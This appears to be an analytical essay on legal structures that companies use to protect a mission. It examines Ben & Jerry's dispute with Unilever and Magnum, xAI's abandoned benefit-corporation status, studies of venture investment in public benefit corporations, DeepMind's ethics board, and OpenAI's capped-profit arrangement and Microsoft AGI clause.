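When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the founders tried to keep part of the company's management out of Unilever's control. The merger agreement provided for an independent board, which controlled the company's social mission and had authority to protect the brand, its reputation and its goodwill. According to a complaint that Fortune (2022) reported, the founders had insisted on explicit language.

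This let the brand do things that a multinational parent would probably not have chosen. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop doing business in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell brand and trademark rights to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, which would have kept the ice cream on sale there. In July 2022 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in Manhattan to block the deal. Few subsidiaries could have brought such a suit, because the parent normally picks the directors who would have to approve it.

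A new dispute began in 2024 and is still in court. Ben & Jerry's independent directors accused Unilever of forcing out the chief executive and the chair and of stopping the brand from expressing political views. Unilever replied that it had acted within its contractual rights (BakeryandSnacks, *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase*, 2026). In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake.

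The company then introduced a retroactive nine-year term limit for the independent board, which ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026. Only the chief executive and a Unilever appointee remained. The plaintiffs also allege that Magnum changed the bylaws to allow board meetings with no independent director present, and that it planned to have a new chair recruit the next board in breach of the merger agreement, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

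The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a nonprofit that the brand funds, asked to join the suit after the brand's owners stopped paying money due under the acquisition agreement, according to the Foundation's account in McQuiston (2026), *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. The court let it join, The Spokesman-Review reported in March 2026 in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. That month, Mittal separately sued Unilever for defamation, alleging that it had threatened to accuse her publicly of financial misconduct unless she left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

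On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the main suit and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He held that neither the independent directors nor the Foundation had the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). Disputes over payments and board governance continue, with Magnum now the main defendant. Magnum welcomed the decision (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*, 2026).

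Unlike Etsy's label, the merger agreement was a binding contract, and it named a body with the authority and motive to defend the mission. That is more than most mission companies have. It seems to have worked for about two decades, in that the board could take positions its owner disliked. But a promise to a company only helps the mission while people who care about it control the company. Once Magnum's side held the remaining board seats, nobody inside Ben & Jerry's was likely to sue Magnum, and Castel did not let the former directors sue in the company's name. The surviving claims may yet show that Magnum had no right to remove the directors. Founders who copy this arrangement would do better to give the independent directors, or an outside body, a right to sue in their own names, and to keep the rules on directors' terms where the owner cannot change them alone.

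### xAI

The AI developer xAI gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation with no known dispute. Elon Musk had founded the company as a rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, and X.AI Corp. filed its articles of incorporation on March 9, 2023, according to Nevada's business portal (SilverFlume, 2023). Peterson reported later that year, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, that it was a Nevada benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as The Decoder quoted it. Nevada law also required the company to assess its performance against that purpose each year and publish a report.

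The purpose did not mention AI or safety. A director could have cited it to justify delaying a dangerous model or releasing a useful one early.

xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024. CNBC found the change in the records of Nevada's secretary of state and reported it in 2025, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. CNBC also found that xAI had not delivered the annual reports. The company seems to have told hardly anyone about the change. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff still described xAI as a public benefit corporation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named xAI that same month among the AI laboratories that used the form, and Fortune (2025) listed it too.

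xAI dropped its benefit status in May 2024, the same month it announced a $6 billion funding round. The round was announced on May 26, and its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity and Valor Equity Partners, according to Fortune (2024). The filings and reports contain nothing that connects the investment to the change, such as a condition in the investment terms or a statement by someone involved. Existing stockholders probably had to approve the change, since most states require their consent to leave benefit status, but their approval wouldn't show that they had pressed for it. Musk was also in litigation with OpenAI at the time, but the evidence that this prompted the change is no stronger.

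MediaPost also notes that xAI began running natural gas turbines at its Memphis data center a month after it dropped the status. Again, the timing shows little about why xAI dropped it. A general duty to weigh society and the environment would hardly have forbidden the turbines, and the company had ignored the reporting duty even while it applied. In 2024 xAI therefore gave up a real legal duty that had produced almost no public record.

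Even if xAI had kept its benefit status, later restructuring would have made it less important. xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket maker, in early 2026, and a benefit clause in xAI's charter would not have bound the parent. In May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*), and in July it took the name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Musk had testified in April that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI suffered from that risk (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*).

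### Veeva

On February 1, 2021, Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, a step Etsy had called untested for listed companies. At a meeting that January, 99% of voting stockholders supported the conversion, including most of Veeva's largest holders, according to Veeva (2021). It needed only a majority because Delaware had dropped the two-thirds requirement six months earlier.

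The new charter term is a balancing duty that closely follows the statute's wording. In its proxy statement for the vote, Veeva lists customers, employees, partners and the communities where it works among the people affected by its conduct.

Veeva converted voluntarily. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021), a spokesman, Shawah, traced the idea to 2014, when managers were drafting a statement on corporate citizenship. He said they had begun discussing conversion with the board 18 months before he spoke, and that PBC status matched how Veeva already operated. That probably helps explain the lopsided vote, since investors were accepting a new duty that managers did not expect to change the company much.

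Some investors asked companies to convert to benefit corporations. Fifteen listed companies held votes on stockholder proposals to do so at their 2021 annual meetings, and none of the fifteen had held such a vote the year before, according to Faegre Drinker. A nonprofit called The Shareholder Commons assisted the campaign.

Veeva's vote shows that investors in a successful listed company may accept a balancing duty, but not how they would react when the duty costs them money. Danone's shareholders had approved its mission status by the same 99%, but some of them soon lost patience.

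### What venture investors do

Single cases are a poor guide to investors in general, because the press covers conflicts more than companies that raise money quietly. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, made an early empirical study of investment in PBCs. Even specialists have described PBC directors' duties inconsistently. The 2021 paper described directors as required to consider a range of interests, although in 2019 Dorff and colleagues had called them "permitted" to do so.

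Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, identified every PBC registered in Delaware through 2024 (5,588 corporations and 513 LLCs) and matched them to venture capital deal records. PBCs made up about 1% of the corporations formed in the state since 2013. New registrations peaked at about 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 in 2023.

Among Delaware start-ups formed between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other companies. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a balancing duty frightened investors. The gap narrows when Chen and Mezzanotti leave out companies that converted later and control for the year of formation, but PBCs are still 2.9 percentage points more likely to raise venture money. The result barely changes when they exclude deals involving impact investors, who formally seek social benefits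 along with returns. The average PBC deal was also slightly larger, at $20.3 million against $18.8 million.

Chen and Mezzanotti use the timing of conversions to argue that investors don't merely put up with PBC status to get deals with the best founders. They found 943 companies that became PBCs at least 30 days after their formation, 372 of which also raised venture capital. Nearly 80% of those 372 converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when investors usually had enough control to block a change they disliked.

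The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Kickstarter, one of the companies in the data, started in 2006, but Delaware had no PBC form until 2013. Any company that raised money before then could only convert afterward. The sample also leaves out companies that converted and then failed to raise venture money. A narrower finding is more persuasive, which is that nearly 12% of the conversions fell in the same quarter as the first investment, about twice the rate of any nearby quarter. This suggests that in at least some deals, investors and founders agreed on the new status as part of the financing.

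Chen and Mezzanotti considered whether PBC status makes companies more valuable, for example because customers like it. This might explain why investors would want a duty that lets directors put something else ahead of returns. Dorff and colleagues had argued that customer appeal should draw PBCs toward consumer businesses. Consumer products and services do account for 28% of venture-backed PBCs, compared with 16.1% of other venture-backed companies. However, PBCs are also overrepresented in business products and services, where customers are less likely to care about PBC status.

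The other explanation is that some investors value the mission themselves. Investors became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after they raised a fund with social aims. More than 20 states have passed laws that restrict public pension funds' use of social or environmental goals in investing. Public pension funds supply over 30% of venture capital, so these laws should reduce demand for PBCs if investors' preferences matter. After a state passed one, the share of local venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. Laws that favored social investing had no matching effect, which suggests that the restrictions affected PBC deals through the pension funds' money rather than the companies' prospects.

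This is good evidence that PBC status does not in itself keep investors away. Anthropic and OpenAI, both PBCs, had a combined value of more than $1.8 trillion in June 2026. But it is not evidence that the status restrains anyone, and Chen and Mezzanotti note that nothing guarantees that a PBC will operate differently from an ordinary company. Investors who care only about money could accept the balancing duty because it lets directors favor returns nearly all the time, while investors who care about the mission could accept it because it lets directors put the mission first. The data fit both explanations, and AI developers probably have investors of both kinds.

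Aguirre (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, worries more about what happens after a company raises money. The article opens with Plum, a start-up that was both a certified B Corp and a PBC and had raised millions from both ordinary and socially minded venture funds. Venture investors make their money by selling their shares through a listing or an acquisition, so even sympathetic investors eventually pass their shares to someone else.

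### After a listing

Once a company's shares trade publicly, anyone can buy them, and the investors who shared the founders' aims may sell. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon question whether PBC status remains valuable in a public company, since Delaware's 2020 amendments made it easier for stockholders to abandon it. Danone kept its benefit status after the leader who championed it was removed, and Veeva became a PBC when it was already public, but two companies are too few to estimate how often companies keep benefit status. Chen and Mezzanotti measured moves into PBC status, not out of it.

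The long-term trend is also unclear. Chen and Mezzanotti connect the fall in new PBCs after 2020 to investors' fading enthusiasm for social goals. NYU Law (2026), which tracks benefit-company laws, has seen new legislation slow over the past five years and leaves open whether interest has declined or most places that want such a law already have one. If demand for benefit status does depend on investors' enthusiasm, a company that adopts it may have to defend it later if investors turn against it.

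There is even less evidence on prices. Chen and Mezzanotti found that venture investors' PBC deals were somewhat more likely to end in a stock-market listing than the same investors' other deals in the same industry and year. This shows that early backers could sell their shares, but not whether public investors paid more or less for them because of the status. Etsy's shares rose 2.4% on the morning Black-and-White called for a sale, but the rise concerned a possible takeover of an ordinary corporation. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2025), whom Chen and Mezzanotti cite, found weaker governance and lower investment among listed Nevada companies after the state gave their managers more freedom to pursue goals besides stockholder value. The law imposed this change on those companies, whereas PBCs choose their status.

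Even if the effect of Veeva's vote on its share price could be isolated, it would provide little evidence of how investors would value a safety mission. Veeva told investors that the new duty matched its existing conduct, so they had no particular reason to revalue the company. An AI developer whose mission might one day require it to hold back its best product is asking investors to accept a much larger possible cost.

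## DeepMind's ethics board and OpenAI's capped profit, 2014 to 2023

DeepMind, a London company that set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), negotiated safety terms with its buyer five years before OpenAI wrote any for its investors. Google created an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in January 2014, Efrati reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014). Little else about the board became public until 2019, when The Economist's magazine 1843 published Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, which drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous.

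By Hodson's account, DeepMind did not have to sell, because it had cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spent much of 2013 negotiating a deal that would bring in Google's money and computers without giving up control. The two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. It also put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under an Ethics Board. A source close to both companies told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board.

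If that is right, the agreement went further than most mission clauses, because it took a decision away from the owner altogether. But it covered only AGI. A model like the one that could help attack power grids would fall outside it unless someone classed it as core AGI technology, and Hodson does not say who would decide that. The agreement also shared a weakness with the one Ben & Jerry's founders had negotiated. Google, as DeepMind's only shareholder, could in principle choose the people who would have to enforce it, unless the panel's members could sue in their own names. Neither Google nor DeepMind is known to have published the text.

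Hodson thought Hassabis also had some informal leverage, because researchers were loyal to him and DeepMind's successes made Google look good. But DeepMind was in a weak financial position. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone, billed £54 million to companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, and lost £282 million.

### The talks that ended in 2021

DeepMind's founders wanted more independence than the 2014 agreement gave them. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) takes these details from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. At the 2017 rate, the pledge would have covered less than three years of DeepMind's losses.

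The options for DeepMind included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. According to *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a 2023 forum post, Google replied that nonprofit status made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021.

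Singh adds that an ethics board of mostly Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this board replaced the 2014 panel or operated alongside it. Executives can advise their employer to hold back a model, but they are poorly placed to overrule the company.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. He stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026 (Time, *Inside Google DeepMind's Reshuffle After CEO Demis Hassabis Steps Aside*, 2026) and is now Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Hindustan Times, *Sir Demis Hassabis*). Any protection that depended on his staff's loyalty to him as chief executive was therefore temporary.

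DeepMind's founders struggled in these talks mainly because they were asking Google to give back rights it had already paid for. OpenAI could set its terms before it took investors' money, and investors who disliked them could choose not to invest.

### Why OpenAI created OpenAI LP

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with no owners to bargain with. The documents in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, show that its directors had full control. The certificate of incorporation ruled out capital stock. The bylaws made the directors the nonprofit's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors or amend the bylaws. The bylaws also limited the board to seven people. By March 2019 it had eight, so the directors had presumably voted to raise the limit.

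A nonprofit can accept gifts but cannot sell shares. When OpenAI (2019) announced its new company in March 2019, it said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and it wanted to offer employees something like start-up equity. It wrote that no existing legal structure struck the right balance, so it had designed its own.

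OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions while limited partners supply money or work and share the profits. Its limited partners were investors and employees, and its general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned. OpenAI later added OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, in 2025 a holding company for the nonprofit, the employees and the other investors owned the majority of OpenAI Global, and OpenAI GP LLC controlled it.

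The nonprofit's control also protected its tax exemption, so the mission-first duty was useful to OpenAI even if no one ever sued over it. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) compares OpenAI's arrangements with a 2004 federal tax ruling about a university that trained teachers through a joint company with a for-profit business. Each side owned half of the company, but the university alone approved the curriculum, materials and instructors, so the training still counted as part of its educational purpose. The ruling did not strictly apply to OpenAI, but OpenAI followed its pattern. Its tax return described a partnership agreement that required the partnership to put charitable purposes ahead of the other partners' profits and avoid endangering the exemption.

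### The purple box

OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees opened with a warning in a large purple box, and the warning has at least two versions. The phrase people usually quote, that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", comes from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC. The 2019 partnership's version, as Aprill and colleagues reproduce it, lacks that phrase but has nearly the same sentences about mission and profit.

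The first seven rows below follow the LLC's warning sentence by sentence, except that one sentence is split into two rows because it covers two points. The other rows list promises OpenAI made elsewhere about its board, profits and rivals.

| Term | Kind | Who could have enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| The investment is risky, and investors may lose their money and see no return | Notice | No one; it asks nothing of OpenAI |
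| Investors would be wise to view the money in the spirit of a donation | Notice | No one |
| The company exists to advance the nonprofit's mission | Duty, in very general terms | Parties to the agreement |
| The duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter's principles comes before any obligation to make a profit | Duty | Parties to the agreement; attorneys general, indirectly, through the nonprofit |
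| The company may never make a profit | Notice | No one |
| The company has no obligation to make a profit | Permission | OpenAI, as a defence against investors |
| The company may reinvest all its cash flow without owing investors anything | Permission | OpenAI, as a defence against investors |
| The nonprofit's board controls the company | A power, which the board may use or not | The nonprofit |
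| Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors may hold a financial stake at one time | Duty | Other directors; attorneys general |
| Directors with a stake may not vote where investors' interests and the mission may conflict | Duty | Other directors; attorneys general |
| Returns above an investor's cap go to the nonprofit | Duty | The nonprofit; attorneys general if it failed to collect |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Duty in wording, with OpenAI judging when it applies | No outsider directly; possibly attorneys general |

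Investors had a contractual right to their share of whatever OpenAI chose to pay out, up to their cap, even though the document they signed compared the investment to a donation. But the notices would have helped OpenAI in court if an investor complained that it had acted unfairly. The investor would have relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, and would have found it hard to claim they had bargained for a profit after signing that document.

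The two permissions gave OpenAI more protection from its investors. Investors had agreed in advance that OpenAI did not have to try to make money for them, so they could not use the argument that won *eBay v. Newmark*. OpenAI was also free to reinvest everything it earned, so even if it became profitable, it could turn down investors who wanted cash and pay them nothing for decades.

The reinvestment term covers research and development in general, so it would also allow OpenAI to spend every dollar on building more powerful models sooner.

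The sentence that puts the mission first ranks the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit", but the next sentence says no such obligation exists, so the mission isn't ranked above anything in particular. A manager who preferred profit, without feeling obliged to seek it, would not contradict the ranking. Whether that manager breached the duty to the mission would depend on what the duty requires, which the warning doesn't explain.

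The two versions of the box also place the duty on different parties. In the 2019 partnership, the duty belonged to the general partner, OpenAI GP LLC, so an identifiable company could breach it. The other version, the LLC's, refers to "the Company's duty", which makes it less clear who has failed when the company neglects the mission. In both cases the nonprofit controlled the party that owed the duty, so if it disliked a decision, it could give different instructions without going to court.

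Investors and employees were parties too, and a few might have wanted to enforce the mission. OpenAI called its investors "mission-aligned", and the first of them included Hoffman's charitable foundation, which might conceivably have sued over a reckless release.

### Directors with a financial stake

OpenAI's rules about its directors matter more than the purple box, because only the nonprofit's board could easily make the company follow its mission. In March 2019 three of the eight directors worked for OpenAI LP: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley.

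The voting rule was potentially strong because OpenAI applied it to any decision in which the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, "including any decisions about making payouts". Whether to delay the power-grid model is plainly such a decision, so only directors with no stake in its earnings should have voted on it. The rule was much stricter than the law for public benefit corporations (PBCs), under which owning stock is not in itself a conflict.

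However, the rule defined independence narrowly. Chan Loui, who co-wrote *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, points out that directors counted as independent if they held no equity in the for-profit company. A director with no equity could still run a business that relied on OpenAI's models or be a close friend of the chief executive. Hoffman's position shows how hard it is to draw the line, because his foundation had invested but any gains would go to the charity rather than to him.

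OpenAI's post does not identify the document that contained these rules. If they were in the nonprofit's bylaws, the directors could have repealed them by their own vote.

*Non-profit motives*, a November 2023 article in The Economist, described OpenAI's board as "answerable only to itself". The board could add or remove members by majority vote, and it alone decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, a decision that also affected Microsoft's rights. This design was intended to let OpenAI resist investors who preferred a quick profit, but it also left investors and the public unable to vote out directors who neglected the mission.

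Aprill and colleagues, writing soon after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023, considered who else might act. They thought only Delaware could settle questions about who sits on the board, but called the state "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits. The federal tax authority would want OpenAI's assets to serve a valid charitable purpose, but generally wouldn't mind if it differed from the one in the certificate. A Delaware court could also authorise a private person to sue, though this is rare.

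They thought that directors forced out by their colleagues might also be able to sue, but OpenAI's bylaws make this doubtful. Delaware lets a charity's members sue on its behalf, but not its directors as such. OpenAI's directors were also its members, which helped anyone still on the board. But under the bylaws in the 2017 filing, directors lost their membership when they left the board. Unless OpenAI later changed that rule, a majority could remove a dissenting director and probably end that person's right to sue by the same vote.

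### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. It therefore promised that if a project with similar values and a serious approach to safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wanted to avoid a race that left developers too little time for safety precautions.

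This term could have cost investors more than any other, because OpenAI might give up its business just when it was about to pay off. OpenAI warned them in the 2019 post that it was "willing to merge" with such an organisation even if that reduced their payouts to zero. Unlike the Charter's promise, which is a duty, the post's wording only permits OpenAI to do this.

The investor agreements gave the promise some legal support by putting the Charter's principles ahead of profit. An investor who had signed one would have had little basis to sue OpenAI for keeping the promise. Forcing an unwilling OpenAI to stop would have been much harder. The rival project had no contract to enforce, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI. A board that wanted to keep going could nearly always find a reason to doubt one or the other.

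An attorney general could still have used the promise as evidence of what the nonprofit was for. Chan Loui makes a similar argument. She reads OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, which does not require OpenAI to be first, and she cites its stated readiness to support a better developer. But the promise to give way to a rival was not part of the nonprofit's stated legal purpose. The 2015 certificate referred to funding AI research and making technology open source "when applicable". A later version, which Chan Loui quotes, adopts the goal of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and replaces open-sourcing with distribution for the public benefit.

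The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, the group that wrote to the attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring, counts the stop-and-assist commitment among the old structure's protections. That is fair with respect to investors, but it is much more doubtful that the commitment would have bound a reluctant board.

### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI limited each investor's total return to a multiple of the money invested. The first investors had a cap of 100 times, so the most that an investor of $10 million could receive was

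$$100 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$1\text{ billion}.$$

If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If the share came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

OpenAI justified the cap of 100 times as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". In 2019 it had about 100 employees, no commercial product, and no plan to earn a return until it had created safe AGI. It also argued that success would produce "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit even with generous caps. This argument works best if one company builds AGI and earns most of the profit. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would replace the caps with ordinary stock, it explained that they had made sense when it seemed there might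 be "one dominant AGI effort". If several developers compete, prices fall and OpenAI's profits are less likely to reach the caps.

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman found in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* that the cap of 100 times an investment applied only to the first round, though many descriptions, including Chan Loui's article, apply it to every investor. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor in advance. In 2019 it wrote only that it expected these caps to be lower, but Aprill and colleagues describe lower caps as a rule. The expectation seems to have held for a while, because in 2021 Altman put the cap in "single digits", apparently for new investments.

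A lower multiple does not necessarily mean that investors can take out less money. An investor who put in $1 billion with a cap of nine could receive $9 billion, nine times as much as the first-round investor who put in $10 million. Later investors also bought in at much higher prices. In late 2023 OpenAI was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion. Leaving aside later share issues that would dilute the stake, someone who bought at $80 billion with a cap of nine would not reach it until the company was worth

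$$9 \times \$80\text{ billion} = \$720\text{ billion}.$$

When OpenAI raised money in April 2025, investors valued it at $300 billion, less than half of that.

### The reported 20% increase

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged the change. At that rate a cap doubles in

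$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.2} \approx 3.8 \text{ years}.$$

The next table shows what would happen if the increase applied to both a first-round cap and a later cap of nine, which stands in for Altman's "single digits".

| Years of increases | First-round cap | Most that $10 million could return in the first round | Later cap, starting at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | $1 billion | 9 times |
| 4 | 207 times | $2.07 billion | 19 times |
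| 10 | 619 times | $6.19 billion | 56 times |
| 20 | 3,834 times | $38.3 billion | 345 times |

A fixed cap limits the total an investor can ever receive, while a cap that grows by 20% a year works more like a limit on the yearly rate of return. If an investor's stake is below the cap when the increases begin and then grows by 20% a year or less, it never reaches the cap, so the nonprofit receives no excess from it.

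There is a reasonable case for the increase. OpenAI could reinvest all its cash for as long as it liked, and a fixed sum is worth less the longer an investor waits for it. A fixed cap would therefore give investors a reason to press for early profits, the pressure the structure was supposed to resist. A rising cap compensates them for waiting, but 20% a year is a very high rate, and the money would come from what the nonprofit would otherwise have received.

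If the reports were right, the parties could also change the cap easily. It was a term in contracts between OpenAI and its investors, and raising it mainly hurt the nonprofit, whose board controlled OpenAI. Directors with a stake should not have voted on the change. An attorney general could have objected that the nonprofit was giving away a charitable asset, but only after learning of the change.

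### Did so high a cap restrain anything?

Stein-Perlman objected to calling OpenAI a "capped-profit company" and preferred to say that it "tends to negotiate profit caps with investors". The difference matters in practice because OpenAI had announced no upper limit on the multiple it could offer. If it badly needed money, it could agree to a higher cap for the next investor.

A hundredfold return is also extremely rare, since an investment must grow by about 58% a year to reach it in ten years. Below that cap, capped investors have the same financial incentives as uncapped ones. Someone whose stake has grown tenfold loses as much from a nine-month delay to the power-grid model as a stockholder in an ordinary company would, and has as much reason to object.

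The cap would change an investor's attitude to risk only when returns neared the limit. An investor about to receive the maximum gains little from further risks and can still lose money if a disaster ruins the company, so they should favour caution, as a lender does. This might have mattered a great deal if OpenAI had reached AGI far ahead of everyone else. It did not affect decisions from 2019 to 2023, when no investor was likely to be close to a hundredfold payout.

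The more serious claim for the cap was that it would share out the profits of AGI, whatever its effect on investors' behaviour. Here too, it helped only in the extreme case where investors reached their caps. *November update* cites 2023 reporting that put the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2%, in addition to its right to everything above the caps. With that stake, if OpenAI had paid out $100 billion and no investor had reached a cap, the nonprofit, which controlled the company, would have received about $2 billion.

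## The clause that limited Microsoft's rights once AGI was reached

The profit cap limited how much money investors could take out of OpenAI, and a separate term limited what Microsoft, its largest investor, could do with OpenAI's technology. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI explained that building a product to cover its costs would have meant changing its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the term from that announcement to its apparent end in April 2026. Neither company has published the contracts, so outsiders know the term only from the companies' statements and from leaks.

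### What Microsoft stood to lose

By November 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website, which VentureBeat quoted, that its nonprofit's board would determine when it had attained AGI. The board then had six members, including three OpenAI executives. OpenAI used its Charter's definition of AGI, which requires a system to do most economically valuable work better than people. Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) and the companies' other commercial terms would not cover a system that met this definition. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had accepted its request to "leave AGI technologies and governance for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

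On that wording, Microsoft would have kept its licence to every earlier model and its capped share of OpenAI's profits. TechRepublic described a harsher term, under which Microsoft's existing licences would end when the board declared AGI, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also describes a declaration as ending Microsoft's access. OpenAI's wording supports the milder reading, but its website only summarised the contract, which may have gone further. The difference would have mattered less over time, since few customers would keep paying for old models once a much better one was on sale elsewhere.

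Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that boards do not usually decide such technical matters, but he saw no legal obstacle. He did expect a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission. When a nonprofit owns a business outright, there are no minority stockholders to object to its priorities. Microsoft's interests, however, could conflict directly with the nonprofit's. Casey also doubted that Microsoft would have agreed that OpenAI owed it no duties. The purple box in OpenAI Global's operating agreement weakens that doubt, because it disclaimed any obligation to make a profit. But the disclaimer would not have settled whether the board had honestly found AGI, and Microsoft could have called the finding a pretext and relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing.

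### The $100 billion definition

In December 2024 The Information reported, drawing on documents OpenAI had given its investors, that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profits. According to a summary of the report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. The documents put that sum at about $100 billion. In November 2023, OpenAI's website still gave only the Charter's definition.

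If the report is right, Microsoft would have lost its access only once OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay the earliest investors in full. The columnist Matt Levine joked in 2023 that OpenAI might one day build a superintelligence, hand its investors a check for their capped return and say "bye". The reported definition came close to making that sequence part of a contract.

It also replaced a test of what the technology could do with a test of how much it could earn. Neither test measures how dangerous a system is, and the two can give opposite results. A system that could do most human jobs might earn little if several developers sold equally good ones, and it would then have stayed within Microsoft's licence. A narrow system could also have met the earnings test by dominating one very lucrative market.

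The financial test was less exact than it looks, because it required a forecast of the profits OpenAI's systems could generate, not a measure of profits already earned. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running at a little over $13 billion a year in late 2025, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed more than seven years to earn $100 billion, even with no costs. A board with a dramatic new system could have predicted much faster growth, and Microsoft could have hired its own forecasters to dispute that prediction.

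### The threat of an early declaration

Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. Windows Central mentions unconfirmed claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would have fit the Charter's definition of AGI poorly, since most economically valuable work is not programming. But the threat of a declaration could have helped OpenAI in negotiations even if OpenAI would have lost in court, because Microsoft would have faced a long period of uncertainty.

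OpenAI also had money to gain. Microsoft reportedly received about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which on $13 billion a year comes to

$$0.20 \times \$13\text{ billion} = \$2.6\text{ billion}.$$

After a declaration of AGI, OpenAI could have kept at least the part of this that came from AGI systems, benefiting its employees and other investors. The clause could therefore set Microsoft against the other investors, with the mission as the stated reason. It is unclear whether OpenAI's rule against interested directors voting would have covered such a conflict.

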